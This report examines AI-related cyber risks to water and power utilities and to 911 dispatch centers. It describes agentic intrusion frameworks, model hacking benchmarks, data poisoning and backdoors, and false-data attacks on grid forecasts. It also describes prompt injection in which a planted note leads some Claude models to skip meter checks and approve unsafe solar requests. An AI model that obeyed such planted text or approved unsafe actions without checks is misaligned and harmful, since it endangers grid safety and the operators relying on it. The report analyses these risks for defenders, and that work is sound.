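By the autumn, attackers were using AI for more than writing scripts. Agentic offensive frameworks are programs in which a language model plans and carries out stages of an intrusion. Many began as tools for security teams to test their own organizations' defenses. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026), an alert issued on November 30, reports "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on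 federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to give a number for federal agencies. CISA doesn't say how many of the incidents reached OT, and an attack on a utility may go no further than its office computers.

The alert's point about speed and scale applies to flaws as well as tactics, because attackers still target the same flaws but in more organizations and by more routes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached much the same view on November 24 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. It also expects AI to make attackers faster and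 more efficient without changing their goals, according to its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

AI could make successful attacks more likely even without new flaws or tactics. A small town's PLC may have been safe for years mainly because nobody with the right skills had looked for it. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a specialized device, or study its manuals, before they could target it. If AI makes an attacker ten times as likely to reach the flawed PLC on a given day, the chance of a successful attack over 175 days rises from 16% to 83%.

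For now, the frameworks are easy to detect. Ampyx Cyber relays two examples from Google's investigators. In one, an AI agent checked its permissions in a cloud account 27 times in 23 seconds. In the other, an agent retried a failed step until it had produced 240 log entries. The NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to detect. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin thinks agents can already scout a network without necessarily setting off alarms.

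A water plant also benefits less than a bank when an attacker is noisy. Detecting the noise depends on someone collecting logs, and many older controllers produce no useful ones. The noise can also do damage, because industrial devices can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt the process, as Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*.

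Demand for help with breaches has grown as well. Ampyx Cyber cites a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most of them saw October breach counts 30% to 100% higher than a year earlier or than in the rest of 2026. The survey doesn't report utilities separately, so it is only weak evidence about OT.

### Tests of planning and of execution

In October 2026, the security company Frenos tested ten AI models to see how much of an attack on a utility they could do. Sabin reports nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan. The models received information about a possible target, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had to work out the steps to a given objective.

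| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

(Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't cut off an attacker.)

Frenos didn't name the models, which makes the spread hard to interpret. Some may have refused requests they could have answered, in which case the low scores would reflect safeguards more than ability. If the models made equal numbers of attempts, each made 252, which leaves a score near a third uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Chance could easily explain the gap between 31.9% and 36.2%, though not the one between 36% and 90%.

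The test measured how well the models could plan from information they were given. A real attacker has to learn the plant's layout and then carry out the plan on equipment that may not behave as expected. Frenos also sells security, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming result. But it used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said better tools could have raised the scores.

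Booz Allen, a consulting firm, tested whether AI models could carry out attacks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. They moved physical equipment and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a compromised point on the network's perimeter, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen also sells security services, and laboratory results may not carry over to a working plant, but this result is a reason to take the Frenos plans seriously.

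*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that water utilities use.

A government test suggests that attackers may not need familiar weaknesses for much longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for models to attack. Despite its name, the hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a fictional commercial research company, not an energy company. AISI gave it strong security controls and did not plant a way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), AISI reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

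KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

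The simulation had no security team watching and contained no OT, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC accepts that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day, it urged every organization to reassess its risks. It expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

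That was a week after the NCSC described attacks that used no new weaknesses. The two findings are compatible, since the NCSC's is about what attackers were doing in the autumn and the other is about what the best models can do. Together, they mean that attackers used only familiar flaws in 2026 but may use new ones in 2027. A power station with one planned outage a year may have only one more chance to prepare.

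### 134,000 industrial hosts

According to Ampyx Cyber, the internet-scanning company Censys counts 134,000 exposed industrial control system hosts, which are machines that answer at an internet address. The figure does not show how many of these machines have flaws or factory passwords, or what they control. A host might run a town's pumps or the heating in an office block. Any such count may also include decoys, since researchers put fake controllers online to study attackers.

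Even so, 134,000 is a small number for an automated attacker. Ampyx Cyber relays Microsoft's account of a China-aligned group that used ARTEX, one of the frameworks CISA named, to try to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organizations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. At that rate, one attempt on each of the 134,000 hosts would take about 46 minutes. Controllers respond differently from cloud services, so the real time might be much longer, but operators can't rely on the number of exposed hosts to keep an attacker from trying theirs.

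If only 1% of the hosts (an invented figure) still accepted a factory password, an attacker could log in to 1,340 of them without exploiting a software flaw, and patching those machines would not prevent it.

### Exposure against patching

Ampyx Cyber concludes that a utility should put its control systems behind a single managed entry point and look after that perimeter "as if it's the whole job". Much of the evidence supports this priority. The Siemens attackers looked for controllers they could reach, and taking a device off the internet protects it against undiscovered flaws as well as weak passwords. The list of actions in CISA's November alert also begins with limiting what is on the internet, and it refers organizations to BOD 26-04 for the order in which to patch.

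The weak point is the trusted supplier, because a plant can close its own internet connection and still have a maintenance link through which the supplier adjusts the PLC. An attacker who takes over the supplier's account appears to be a legitimate user. Microsoft's report on the same China-aligned group describes a supply-chain compromise involving ConnectWise, whose software lets service companies manage their customers' computers remotely. In several cases the group had privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after first contact. The group compromised office and cloud systems, but water plants also rely on outside firms for remote maintenance.

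Suppliers can create exposure as well as pass on an attack. The five-agency Siemens advisory warns that owners may not realize their PLCs are exposed when an outside firm has remote access to them. A plant manager could then wrongly report, in good faith, that nothing is on the internet. This limits Ampyx Cyber's argument that the owner controls exposure, because owners can control only the exposure they know about.

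Complete isolation has failed too. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control network had no internet connection. It probably got in on USB sticks, and it used several Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't yet know about, so patching would not have been enough either. Stuxnet took great skill and, most analysts believe, the resources of a state, so it isn't the kind of attack a small water plant should worry about first. AISI's result gives reason to ask whether such attacks will continue to require that much skill and those resources.

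Disconnecting the PLC cut *r* from 0.2% to 0.02%. The remaining 0.02% comes from suppliers, laptops and USB sticks, so more work on the internet connection won't reduce it. If an attacker gets inside, *r* for that day is close to 100%, and the plant's safety depends on *s*. The attacker then has an even chance of succeeding against the unpatched PLC, but only a 5% chance against the patched one with a strong password. Staff might also have little time to react once the perimeter has failed, judging by Booz Allen's 16-minute figure. Securing the perimeter is therefore a sensible place to start, but it isn't enough on its own.

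A single entry point also changes which patches are urgent. The remote-access gateway now faces the internet in place of the controllers behind it, so a flaw in the gateway exposes them all. The NCSC wants organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. That isn't feasible for a chlorine PLC, but it is much more realistic for a gateway, because the pump keeps dosing while the gateway restarts. The PLC's own patch can wait for the next outage if someone has checked who else can reach the PLC in the meantime.

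## The weaknesses that AI components add

A utility with no AI could have suffered every attack in the previous section. Adding a model gives an attacker more to tamper with, including the model's training data, the readings and documents it uses, and the supplier's software around it. An attacker who tampers with one of these may not need to log in to a controller, because the model may make the harmful change itself or lead an operator to make it.

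### Corrupted training data

The water plant's anomaly detector learned what normal chlorine readings look like from years of stored data. Anyone who can change those data before training can change which readings the detector later flags. The attacker needs write access to the plant's historian, the supplier's copy of the data or an outside dataset that the supplier mixed in. If the attacker adds enough low readings marked as normal, the detector may fail to flag a real underdose months later.

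A backdoor is a narrower version of the same attack. The model gives a wrong answer only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Thapa and colleagues note that such a model can pass standard validation if the test data don't contain the trigger. Test data usually don't contain it, because only the attacker knows what it is.

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates this attack on the grid, with the attacker raising a share of the past load values by a set percentage. A forecasting model fitted to that history tends to overestimate demand, so the utility pays for power it doesn't need. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) compares three designs for models that stand in for the calculation of how much each generator should produce. One design repairs the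 model's answer afterward. This step can presumably keep a corrupted model's answer within the grid's limits, although the answer may still be needlessly expensive.

At the water plant, fixed alarm limits and laboratory samples would still reveal the underdose. Because the tampering has to happen before training, engineers with a clean older copy of the data also have a chance to find it before the model goes into service.

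### Altered inputs at run time

An attacker who can't reach the training data may be able to alter the finished model's inputs. This can be easier because some inputs come from outside the utility. Load forecasts, for example, depend on weather data that often arrive from another company over the internet.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated an attack on those weather data during recovery from a blackout. A utility restores power in stages, and at each stage it must match generation to the load it reconnects. The test system was a standard model of a local network with 123 connection points, split into four microgrids, each able to run on its own generators. The attacker could query the forecasting model and see its forecasts, but knew nothing of its inner workings and could change only the weather inputs.

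| Microgrid | Fewest changed weather entries that made the plan fail | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan did not fail | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% |

The forecasting errors behind these failures could be tiny. At the stage where microgrid 4 failed, the forecast load was 2,822 kW and the actual load was 2,844 kW, a difference of 0.8%. The generators that hold the microgrid steady could not increase their output fast enough to cover the difference. An error of about the same size had done no harm one stage earlier, when those generators had more room to adjust.

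The 81% figure depends more on the plan than on the attacker. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate unless somebody tampers with it, but real forecasts for a small area are often off by more than 0.8%, so a plan with so little margin would probably fail even without an attack. An operator who was 22 kW short could also reconnect fewer customers at first, which would leave far less than 81% of the load without power.

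In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) reduced factories' savings by altering the inputs to the electricity price forecasts that the factories use to schedule production in cheap hours. They found that the direction of a change can matter more than its size. If an attacker adds the same amount to every hour's forecast price, the cheapest hours stay the same and so does the schedule. A smaller change that makes an expensive hour look cheap costs the factory money.

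Physics limits these attacks on the grid. Voltages and power flows have to obey the laws of electric circuits, so operators already run a test, called bad-data detection, for measurements that don't fit together. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for an engineering society, compares grid attacks with attacks on image recognition, where changes too small for a person to see can make a model mislabel a photograph. Against a model that looks for false grid data, the same technique mostly fails, because the conventional test catches the altered measurements before they reliably fool the model. More elaborate attacks can get past both the test and the model, but doing so usually reduces the physical damage they cause.

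The conventional test is weaker where the utility has few measurements to compare. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a 123-point network with 26 solar installations and requests to export more power from some of them. Before approving a request, a software gate estimated the state of the network and calculated whether any voltage would exceed its limit. The attacker controlled all the readings that reached the utility through the solar suppliers' clouds and knew the utility's network model, but could not alter the utility's own sensors or its customers' smart meters.

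The largest change to any reported voltage was typically about 0.5%. The attack raised the share of unsafe requests that the gate approved from 1% to 95%, and the bad-data test detected almost nothing. When Xia added a check against up to four smart meters that the attacker couldn't reach, the gate approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests but also rejected 22% of safe ones. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, so a real utility should see fewer mistakes of both kinds. An attacker who planned around the meter check still got 20% of unsafe requests through.

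### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which parts it should follow as instructions. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker enters text into the model's prompt, from indirect injection, where the text is in a web page, document, email or retrieved record. In an agent, the planted text can also change which tool the agent uses, what values it enters and how it interprets the result.

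Indirect injection may require very little access. A contractor with no password for any control system can give text to an assistant that reads maintenance tickets by adding a note to one. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024) showed in an early simulation that planted text could make models mislabel messages about incidents at renewable energy plants.

Later tests give the models a larger role. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), five language-model agents run a simulated nuclear plant while an attacker sends them messages through a few outside channels. According to Xia's summary, persistent attackers could cause such a team to lose critical safety functions. No real nuclear plant is known to run its control room this way, so the result is mainly a warning against doing so.

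Xia's own test is closer to current uses. Three of Anthropic's Claude models handled the solar requests, with tools for estimating the network's state and reading smart meters. Under the false-data attacks alone, none of the 174 unsafe requests ended in a voltage violation. The models usually checked the meters without being told to, found that the estimate was too low, and cut back or refused the request. A simple program that trusted the estimate approved all the unsafe requests.

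Xia then added a note that appeared to come from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that verification wasn't required. The models now fully approved 3 of 87 unsafe requests. Haiku, the smallest model, approved two without reading a meter. Sonnet, the mid-sized model, approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Opus, the largest, approved none. Three cases are too few to rank the models, but they show that a check the model can choose to skip is a weak safeguard. When Xia put the stricter gate outside the models, where no note could influence it, it blocked all three requests.

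Because the models were cautious, they released only 68% to 76% of the power that was safe to release. A utility under pressure to connect solar power might instruct its agents to be less careful, and the results might then be worse.

### Compromised models and updates

An attacker can also tamper with the product before the utility receives it, by taking control of something such as a model file in a public repository, a software library or the supplier's update system. The AI may then make whatever mistake the attacker chose. The altered product may also contain ordinary malicious code that attacks the computer it runs on without changing the model's answers.

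In a July 2025 case outside the utility sector, an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, and put malicious instructions into the official product. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper on AI infrastructure by the US policy group ARI, reports that the compromised extension had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

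Digital signatures would not necessarily have helped. A signature shows that a file came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since, but the supplier's official release contained the malicious instructions. A utility has to test how an update behaves, or at least wait while others do. The slow approvals that keep the chlorine PLC unpatched for months are useful here, because somebody else may discover a malicious update before the plant installs it.

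An operator also has to know that it has the affected component. According to Thapa and colleagues, the tools for listing an AI product's components are immature. No such list would include "shadow AI", their term for AI tools that employees use without approval, such as a public chatbot that an engineer consults about a faulty pump.

### Connections to a vendor's cloud

Suppose the water plant's detector sends its readings to the supplier's cloud for analysis. An attacker who takes over the supplier's systems, or the account that manages the connection, may have a route into the plant. This connection adds to the PLC's exposure even if the model makes no errors.

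CISA and its partners recommend that the plant push data out and give the outside system no standing access to the OT network. An attacker in the supplier's cloud could still read the data or send the plant bad advice, but couldn't use that link to log in to the PLC. The agencies also tell owners to ask whether the AI can run on site, and to obtain the right to turn off AI features.

One-way links don't suit equipment that the utility has to coordinate but doesn't own. Solar installations are the main example, since their readings often reach the utility through the suppliers' clouds, and the suppliers may be able to send commands back. Xia cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 flaws in the equipment and cloud platforms of three major suppliers. The flaws could have let attackers take over whole fleets of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid.

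Network diagrams and control logic sent outside the plant stay useful to an attacker for years. CISA and its partners also warn that a model trained on plant measurements may retain those measurements longer than the plant intended.

### One model, many operators

If fifty water companies buy the same detector, an attacker who corrupts it at the supplier reaches all fifty. The companies also share any accidental flaws, so a detector that misreads a rare sensor fault will probably do so at every plant where that fault occurs.

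ARI points out that a handful of companies build the large general-purpose models behind most AI tools, and that these models' training data overlap substantially. NIST calls many organizations' reliance on the same model "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that their systems may then fail at the same time, as they could with the shared PLCs discussed earlier.

Buying from different suppliers helps less than it seems to. Models with overlapping training data can fail on the same inputs, and Xia mentions older experiments in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than chance would predict. A shared model also has advantages, because the supplier can test it more thoroughly than a small water company could test its own, and can correct it for everyone. Staggered updates keep some of that benefit, because a bad version reaches a few plants before the rest.

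There is little direct evidence on how AI failures spread between infrastructure operators. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, only 23 cover this subject, while 157 cover new capabilities for attackers and defenders. Ordinary software provides a better-documented precedent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at US emergency centers.

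### The grid assistant, step by step

Thapa and colleagues explain five "dimensions" of risk using their grid scenario, in which a tired operator accepts an unsafe switching action. The dimensions are questions to ask about any incident. They need not arise in a fixed order, but in this scenario they roughly follow the sequence of events.

1. The attacker uses AI to study how the grid company writes its procedures and to draft a convincing false one. The review's name for new abilities of this kind is capability emergence, which also covers what AI lets defenders do.
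2. The attacker gets the false procedure into a source that the assistant searches, for instance by breaking into the system that distributes manuals. This is the infiltration pathway. The text may sit there for months before anyone asks a question that retrieves it.
3. Equipment fails during a busy shift, and the operator asks the assistant what to do. It finds the false procedure and recommends a switching action that looks routine, which the operator approves. The dimension here is control authority, meaning who or what really determines the outcome. Formally the operator decided, but the attacker had written the only option on the screen.
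4. The switching puts more load on neighboring lines, or leaves protective equipment with the wrong settings. Other software picks up the same false information and plans around it. The review calls this cross-system propagation.
5. Staff see that something is wrong but can't tell whether the equipment, the operator or the assistant caused it. The company and the supplier each expect the other to investigate. How well they cope depends on their response capacity, which includes skills, rehearsed procedures and a clear idea of who is in charge.

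The company could interrupt this sequence at several points. Step 2 is harder for the attacker if only named engineers can change the manuals and the system records each change. At step 3, a separate calculation that doesn't rely on the same false information could show what the switching would do to the network. Relays that take no settings from the assistant or the software around it would still protect the lines at step 4.

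Relying on the operator's alertness is less promising. ARI cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which covered 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military and found that people check less carefully once an automated system has given them an answer. Most of that research was on simpler software, but people are unlikely to be more suspicious of a language model that explains its recommendation in fluent prose.

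The framework explains well why a corrupted manual is more than a document-security problem, but it doesn't show how likely the whole sequence is. The one relevant measurement is fairly reassuring. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural power network run by a chain of three AI agents: one forecast load and solar output, one estimated voltages, and one decided how to use batteries and solar power. The study planted 257 episodes of error in the first two agents, and only 3 led to an unsafe action on the network. However, the simulation covered a single network, and no attacker chose the errors for maximum effect.

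### Attack or ordinary failure

Most of the unsafe actions in Bahi and Masrur's simulation came from errors in the third agent's own output. In the worst case, that agent got a unit or scale wrong, and the voltage rose to 6.7% above its nominal value, past the 5% limit. Every measurement was correct and no agent reported a problem.

AI components can fail in this way without an attacker. Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant or its surroundings change and the model's training data no longer describe them. Language models also fabricate answers. The symptoms can look just like those of an attack:

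| What staff notice | Ordinary cause | Attack with the same symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The detector no longer flags low chlorine | The plant changed its treatment process after training | Corrupted training data or altered readings |
| The load forecast is 10% too low | A heat wave unlike anything in the training data | Altered weather data |
| The assistant recommends a wrong switching step | A fabricated answer or an outdated manual | Text planted in the manual |
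| A device contacts an unfamiliar internet address | The supplier moved its cloud service | A compromised update |

Monitoring often can't distinguish attacks from other causes of failure. Zografopoulos and colleagues explain that instruments can detect an abnormal voltage without showing whether an attack, a fault, a wrong setting or the weather caused it. A real fault on the grid can also produce bursts of network traffic that look like an intrusion. If the error comes from a language model, staff may be unable to reproduce it because the model's answers vary.

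Honest errors can also do as much damage as an attack. In some of Xia's simulations, the only problem was that the utility's records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three phases (separate electrical circuits). The standard gate then approved 42% of unsafe requests. The Claude models caused violations in 5 of 69 unsafe requests with this error, compared with 3 of 87 with the attacker's false data and planted note. These numbers are too small to show that bad records are worse, but a utility that guarded only against attackers would miss a large part of the problem.

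In the first few minutes, it may not matter much whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary fault, because the operator can switch the model off, rely on fixed limits and take an independent measurement either way. The cause matters a great deal afterward. Staff usually correct drift by retraining the model on recent data, but if an attacker has been altering those data, retraining will teach the model to treat the attack as normal. If staff wrongly assume an attack, they may shut down connections they need to fix an ordinary fault.

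Good records make investigations easier. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs, and giving the system its own identity in the logs so that nobody confuses its actions with a person's. These logs could show, for example, that an AI assistant quoted a manual that somebody had edited the previous night. They would help less with a false sensor reading, which looks the same in a log as a true one.

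### Whether attackers need the AI

No publicly confirmed attack on a utility appears to have gone through one of its AI components. One possible reason is that attackers don't need to corrupt a model when they can still find PLCs with factory passwords. The attackers in the Siemens campaign used AI to write scripts, but broke in through exposed controllers. The closest case may be a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* mentions this attack but does not indicate that the attackers altered a forecast.

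The experiments in this section are all simulations, so they don't change that record. Several also give the attacker a lot of help. For example, Xia's attacker starts with control of every solar installation's readings and a copy of the utility's network model, and someone with that much access might have simpler ways to cause harm.

Many of the weaknesses that AI adds are versions of older problems. Thapa and colleagues classify corrupted training data as an inherited problem that large AI supply chains make worse. Malicious updates and risky supplier connections are familiar from ordinary software, and engineers studied false data injection on the grid long before utilities had language models. Prompt injection is the clearest exception, because conventional control software doesn't take instructions from the text of a manual.

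Still, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Few utilities let AI act without human approval, so attackers have had few opportunities. And if most utilities can't reconstruct what an AI system read and did, as Wilden's expert believes, an investigator might mistake a successful attack for drift or operator error.

The manager's priorities are right for a small water plant with an exposed PLC, where money would do more good taking the PLC off the internet than protecting the anomaly detector. The argument is weaker for a utility that has already closed the easy routes in, because its AI supplier's cloud connection may be the most exposed point left. It is weakest where a model acts without approval, because a load-balancing model inside a PLC can be the most direct way for a false reading to cause a physical change, even on a network with strong passwords and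 up-to-date patches.

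## Emergency call-taking and dispatch

AI in an emergency communications center (ECC) works on what callers say and doesn't control physical equipment such as pumps or breakers, so a mistake leads to a wrong address, a longer wait or an ambulance sent to the wrong patient first. Exposure is also harder to reduce than at a water plant, which can take its chlorine PLC off the internet, because an ECC has to accept calls from anyone who dials 911.

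### Five uses of AI and how each can fail

CISA's overview of AI in emergency communications centers, current to March 2025, lists several early users. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant introduced in December 2022 handles up to 40% of calls to the administrative (non-emergency) lines. Charleston County, South Carolina, has a similar assistant called Matthew. Nashville began transcribing calls live in June 2024. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software picks out keywords that suggest a critical incident and alerts a supervisor, who can listen in.

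The table shows what could happen when such a tool is slow, wrong or unavailable. These are plausible consequences, not recorded cases.

| Use | The tool is slow | The tool is wrong | The tool is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering non-emergency calls | Callers hang up, and some dial 911 instead | A caller with mild chest pain gets the number of a clinic | Staff have to answer these calls as well as 911 |
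| Transcription | The call-taker types without waiting for it | A wrong house number goes into the dispatch record | The call-taker listens and types, as before |
| Translation | Every question and answer takes longer | The call-taker acts on something the caller never said | The center has to bring in an interpreter by phone |
| Spotting urgent calls | The alert comes after the call-taker has noticed | A serious call gets no alert, or a false alarm distracts a supervisor | Supervisors have to notice serious calls themselves |
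| Suggesting priority | The dispatcher decides without it | A stroke patient waits behind a minor crash | Staff rank calls from written protocols |

A wrong answer from an AI tool usually does more harm than no answer, because staff can see when a tool has stopped and do the job themselves. Call-takers can check a transcript against what they hear, but translations are the hardest to check because they don't speak the caller's language. If the software mistranslates the name of a medicine a child has swallowed, the mistake could go straight into the record.

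Translation may also save the most time. According to CISA, Orleans Parish in Louisiana and other ECCs process calls 70% faster because they no longer need an outside translator. CISA doesn't explain how this was measured. A ten-minute call would take three minutes if the figure means 70% less time, but nearly six if it means 70% more calls per hour.

A wrong priority can hurt someone who isn't on the line. If software ranks a minor crash too high, the nearest ambulance goes there, and the stroke patient who calls next has to wait for one from farther away. (EU law classes AI that ranks emergency calls as high-risk.)

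Losing the assistant on the administrative lines can also slow down 911. At 79% of centers, the same people answer emergency and non-emergency calls, according to a survey described in Police1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout* (2025). Suppose one of these centers gets 100 administrative calls an hour and the assistant handles 40. If the assistant fails, staff have to answer 100 administrative calls instead of 60, an increase of two-thirds, while also answering 911 calls.

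### Harm that may leave no trace

Everyone in a blackout knows about it, and the utility can work out how long it lasted and how many customers lost power. Some harm is hard to count, such as the death of a patient whose oxygen machine stopped, but investigators know where and when to look. Hospitals and other critical sites also have generators, which give the grid operator some time to restore power.

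A dispatch failure harms people who need help during it, often within minutes. By a commonly cited estimate, a person in cardiac arrest loses roughly a tenth of their remaining chance of survival with each minute without CPR or a defibrillator, or about 40% of the original chance after five minutes. Call-takers normally coach callers through CPR, so someone who can't get through loses that help as well as the ambulance. If the patient dies, the death certificate will probably list a cardiac cause and not mention the dispatch failure.

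An AI error can be even harder to find. Suppose a model gives a stroke too low a priority and the ambulance arrives 12 minutes later than it should have. The log would show a call answered promptly, a unit sent and a patient taken to the hospital. The call recording would reveal the mistake, but only if someone had a reason to play it. Even then, nobody could be certain that an earlier ambulance would have changed the outcome.

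### Ways to attack a center

In a call flood, or telephony denial of service, an attacker places so many calls that real callers can't get through. CISA's *Transition to Next Generation 911 (NG911)* lists call floods, ransomware, and other malware as common threats to 911 centers, and includes a case study of a center that faced a flood attack over several years.

Synthetic voices could make call floods more effective by keeping call-takers on the line longer. Suppose a center has ten call-takers and an average call lasts two minutes, so it can handle five calls a minute. If the attacker's calls are silent and staff hang up after 15 seconds, the attacker needs 40 calls a minute to keep everyone busy. If a synthetic caller can hold a conversation for two minutes, five calls a minute are enough. A phone company that looks for unusual call volumes might also mistake the smaller flood for normal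 traffic on a busy evening.

A center could reasonably use AI to flag synthetic voices for a quick initial check by a person, but it couldn't safely reject calls just because they were flagged. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of synthetic callers and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. On an ordinary day with 10 synthetic callers in 1,000, it would flag about 59 people, of whom about 50 would be real. During a flood of synthetic calls, nearly everyone it flagged would be fake, but it would still flag one real caller in 20. Some of those real callers may be people with speech impairments who use a computer-generated voice to talk.

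In "swatting", a caller reports an invented violent crime so that armed police will go to a victim's home. One convincing call is enough. With synthetic voices, one person could also pose as several witnesses to the same shooting, and dispatchers generally treat independent reports as confirmation. Units sent to the false address are unavailable for real calls.

If a language model summarizes calls or suggests their priority, callers can try prompt injection without access to any of the center's computers, because the transcript of their words becomes part of the model's input. People who text 911 can try it the same way.

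Ransomware usually reaches a dispatch center through a network the center shares with other offices. A city's dispatchers may use the same servers and internet connection as its building-permit clerks, so an infected e-mail at city hall can stop the dispatch software. TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026) mentions that ransomware took services in Foster City, California, offline for more than a week earlier that year.

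Centers that share a software supplier run the same risk as water companies that buy the same detector. Dispatch has an added problem because the neighboring center that would normally help may have lost the same software.

Internet-based emergency calling widens several of these routes. The older analog network mainly carried voice calls from phone companies. CISA explains that the newer network connects centers to the internet, wireless networks and ordinary phone networks, and lets them receive text, images and video. Centers need software to open each kind of file, and that software can have flaws. They can't refuse files from strangers, because any of those files may show a real emergency, such as a fire.

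The new network can also make it easier to send calls to another center when one fails. CISA credits it with a level of resilience that the old network couldn't provide. Rerouting only helps if the other center has staff to spare and doesn't depend on whatever has failed.

Attacks cause only a small share of outages. In the survey that Police1 describes, 88% of centers had at least one outage in the previous year, up from 75% the year before. Only 9% had suffered a call flood or other cyberattack, so at least 79% had an outage without reporting any attack.

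### Four outages in 2026

| Place and start | What failed | Fallback | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suisun City, California, August 7 | The city's whole computer network, including dispatch and records | The county dispatch center | At least three days |
| Oakland, California, October 21 | Phone lines, internet and dispatch software | County and fire dispatch centers, after 75 minutes | About a day for the software, longer for the phones |
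| Vermont, November 16 | The dispatch and records system that most agencies share | Paper, radio, phone and older systems | More than three weeks |
| Chicago, November 24 | Incoming 911 phone service | A backup line that took one call at a time | 90 minutes |

Only the Suisun City case involved confirmed malware. TechSpot reports that it infected systems supporting 911 routing, police and fire dispatch, and records in this city of about 30,000 people. The network shuts down automatically when it detects an intruder, and this shutdown took dispatch offline. The design was sensible only because the Solano County center could take over. Officials said emergency calls and responses continued without interruption. They had not identified the malware as ransomware or named a suspect. On August 10 they still had no restoration date because staff had to inspect every network function before switching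 it back on.

Oakland's computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software froze at about 8:30 p.m., and calls stopped arriving. Alameda County's dispatchers began taking the city's calls at around 9:45 p.m., according to *911 System Goes Down In Oakland For Unknown Reasons* (Barmann, 2026). Oakland's dispatchers moved to the county center and the city's fire dispatch center. The next day, the police were responding only to Priority One calls, the most urgent category.

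KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption* (2026) attributes the outage to damaged fiber-optic and copper lines. The phones, internet and CAD all failed (Police1, *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues*, 2026), presumably because they depended on the same lines. The police chief called the level of disruption "not normal" and said officers were investigating a possible crime (Barmann, *Friday Morning Constitutional*, 2026). Someone may have cut the lines deliberately, but there is no report of a cyberattack. CAD and the internet were working again by Thursday evening, about a day after the failure, but phone service was still affected (Russell and Kirkwood, *Oakland police computer-aided dispatch back online but phone service still down*, 2026).

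CrossWind, which provides Vermont's Valcour dispatch and records system, warned the state late on November 16 of a potential security incident. The state took Valcour offline that night, according to Flavin (2026), in *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline*, or the next morning, according to Solsaa (2026), in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*. Nearly all of the state's police agencies and many fire and ambulance services use Valcour, as DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026) reports. By November 19, officials had not said whether anyone had breached the system, so the state may have shut it down without a breach, though it could hardly have known that at the time.

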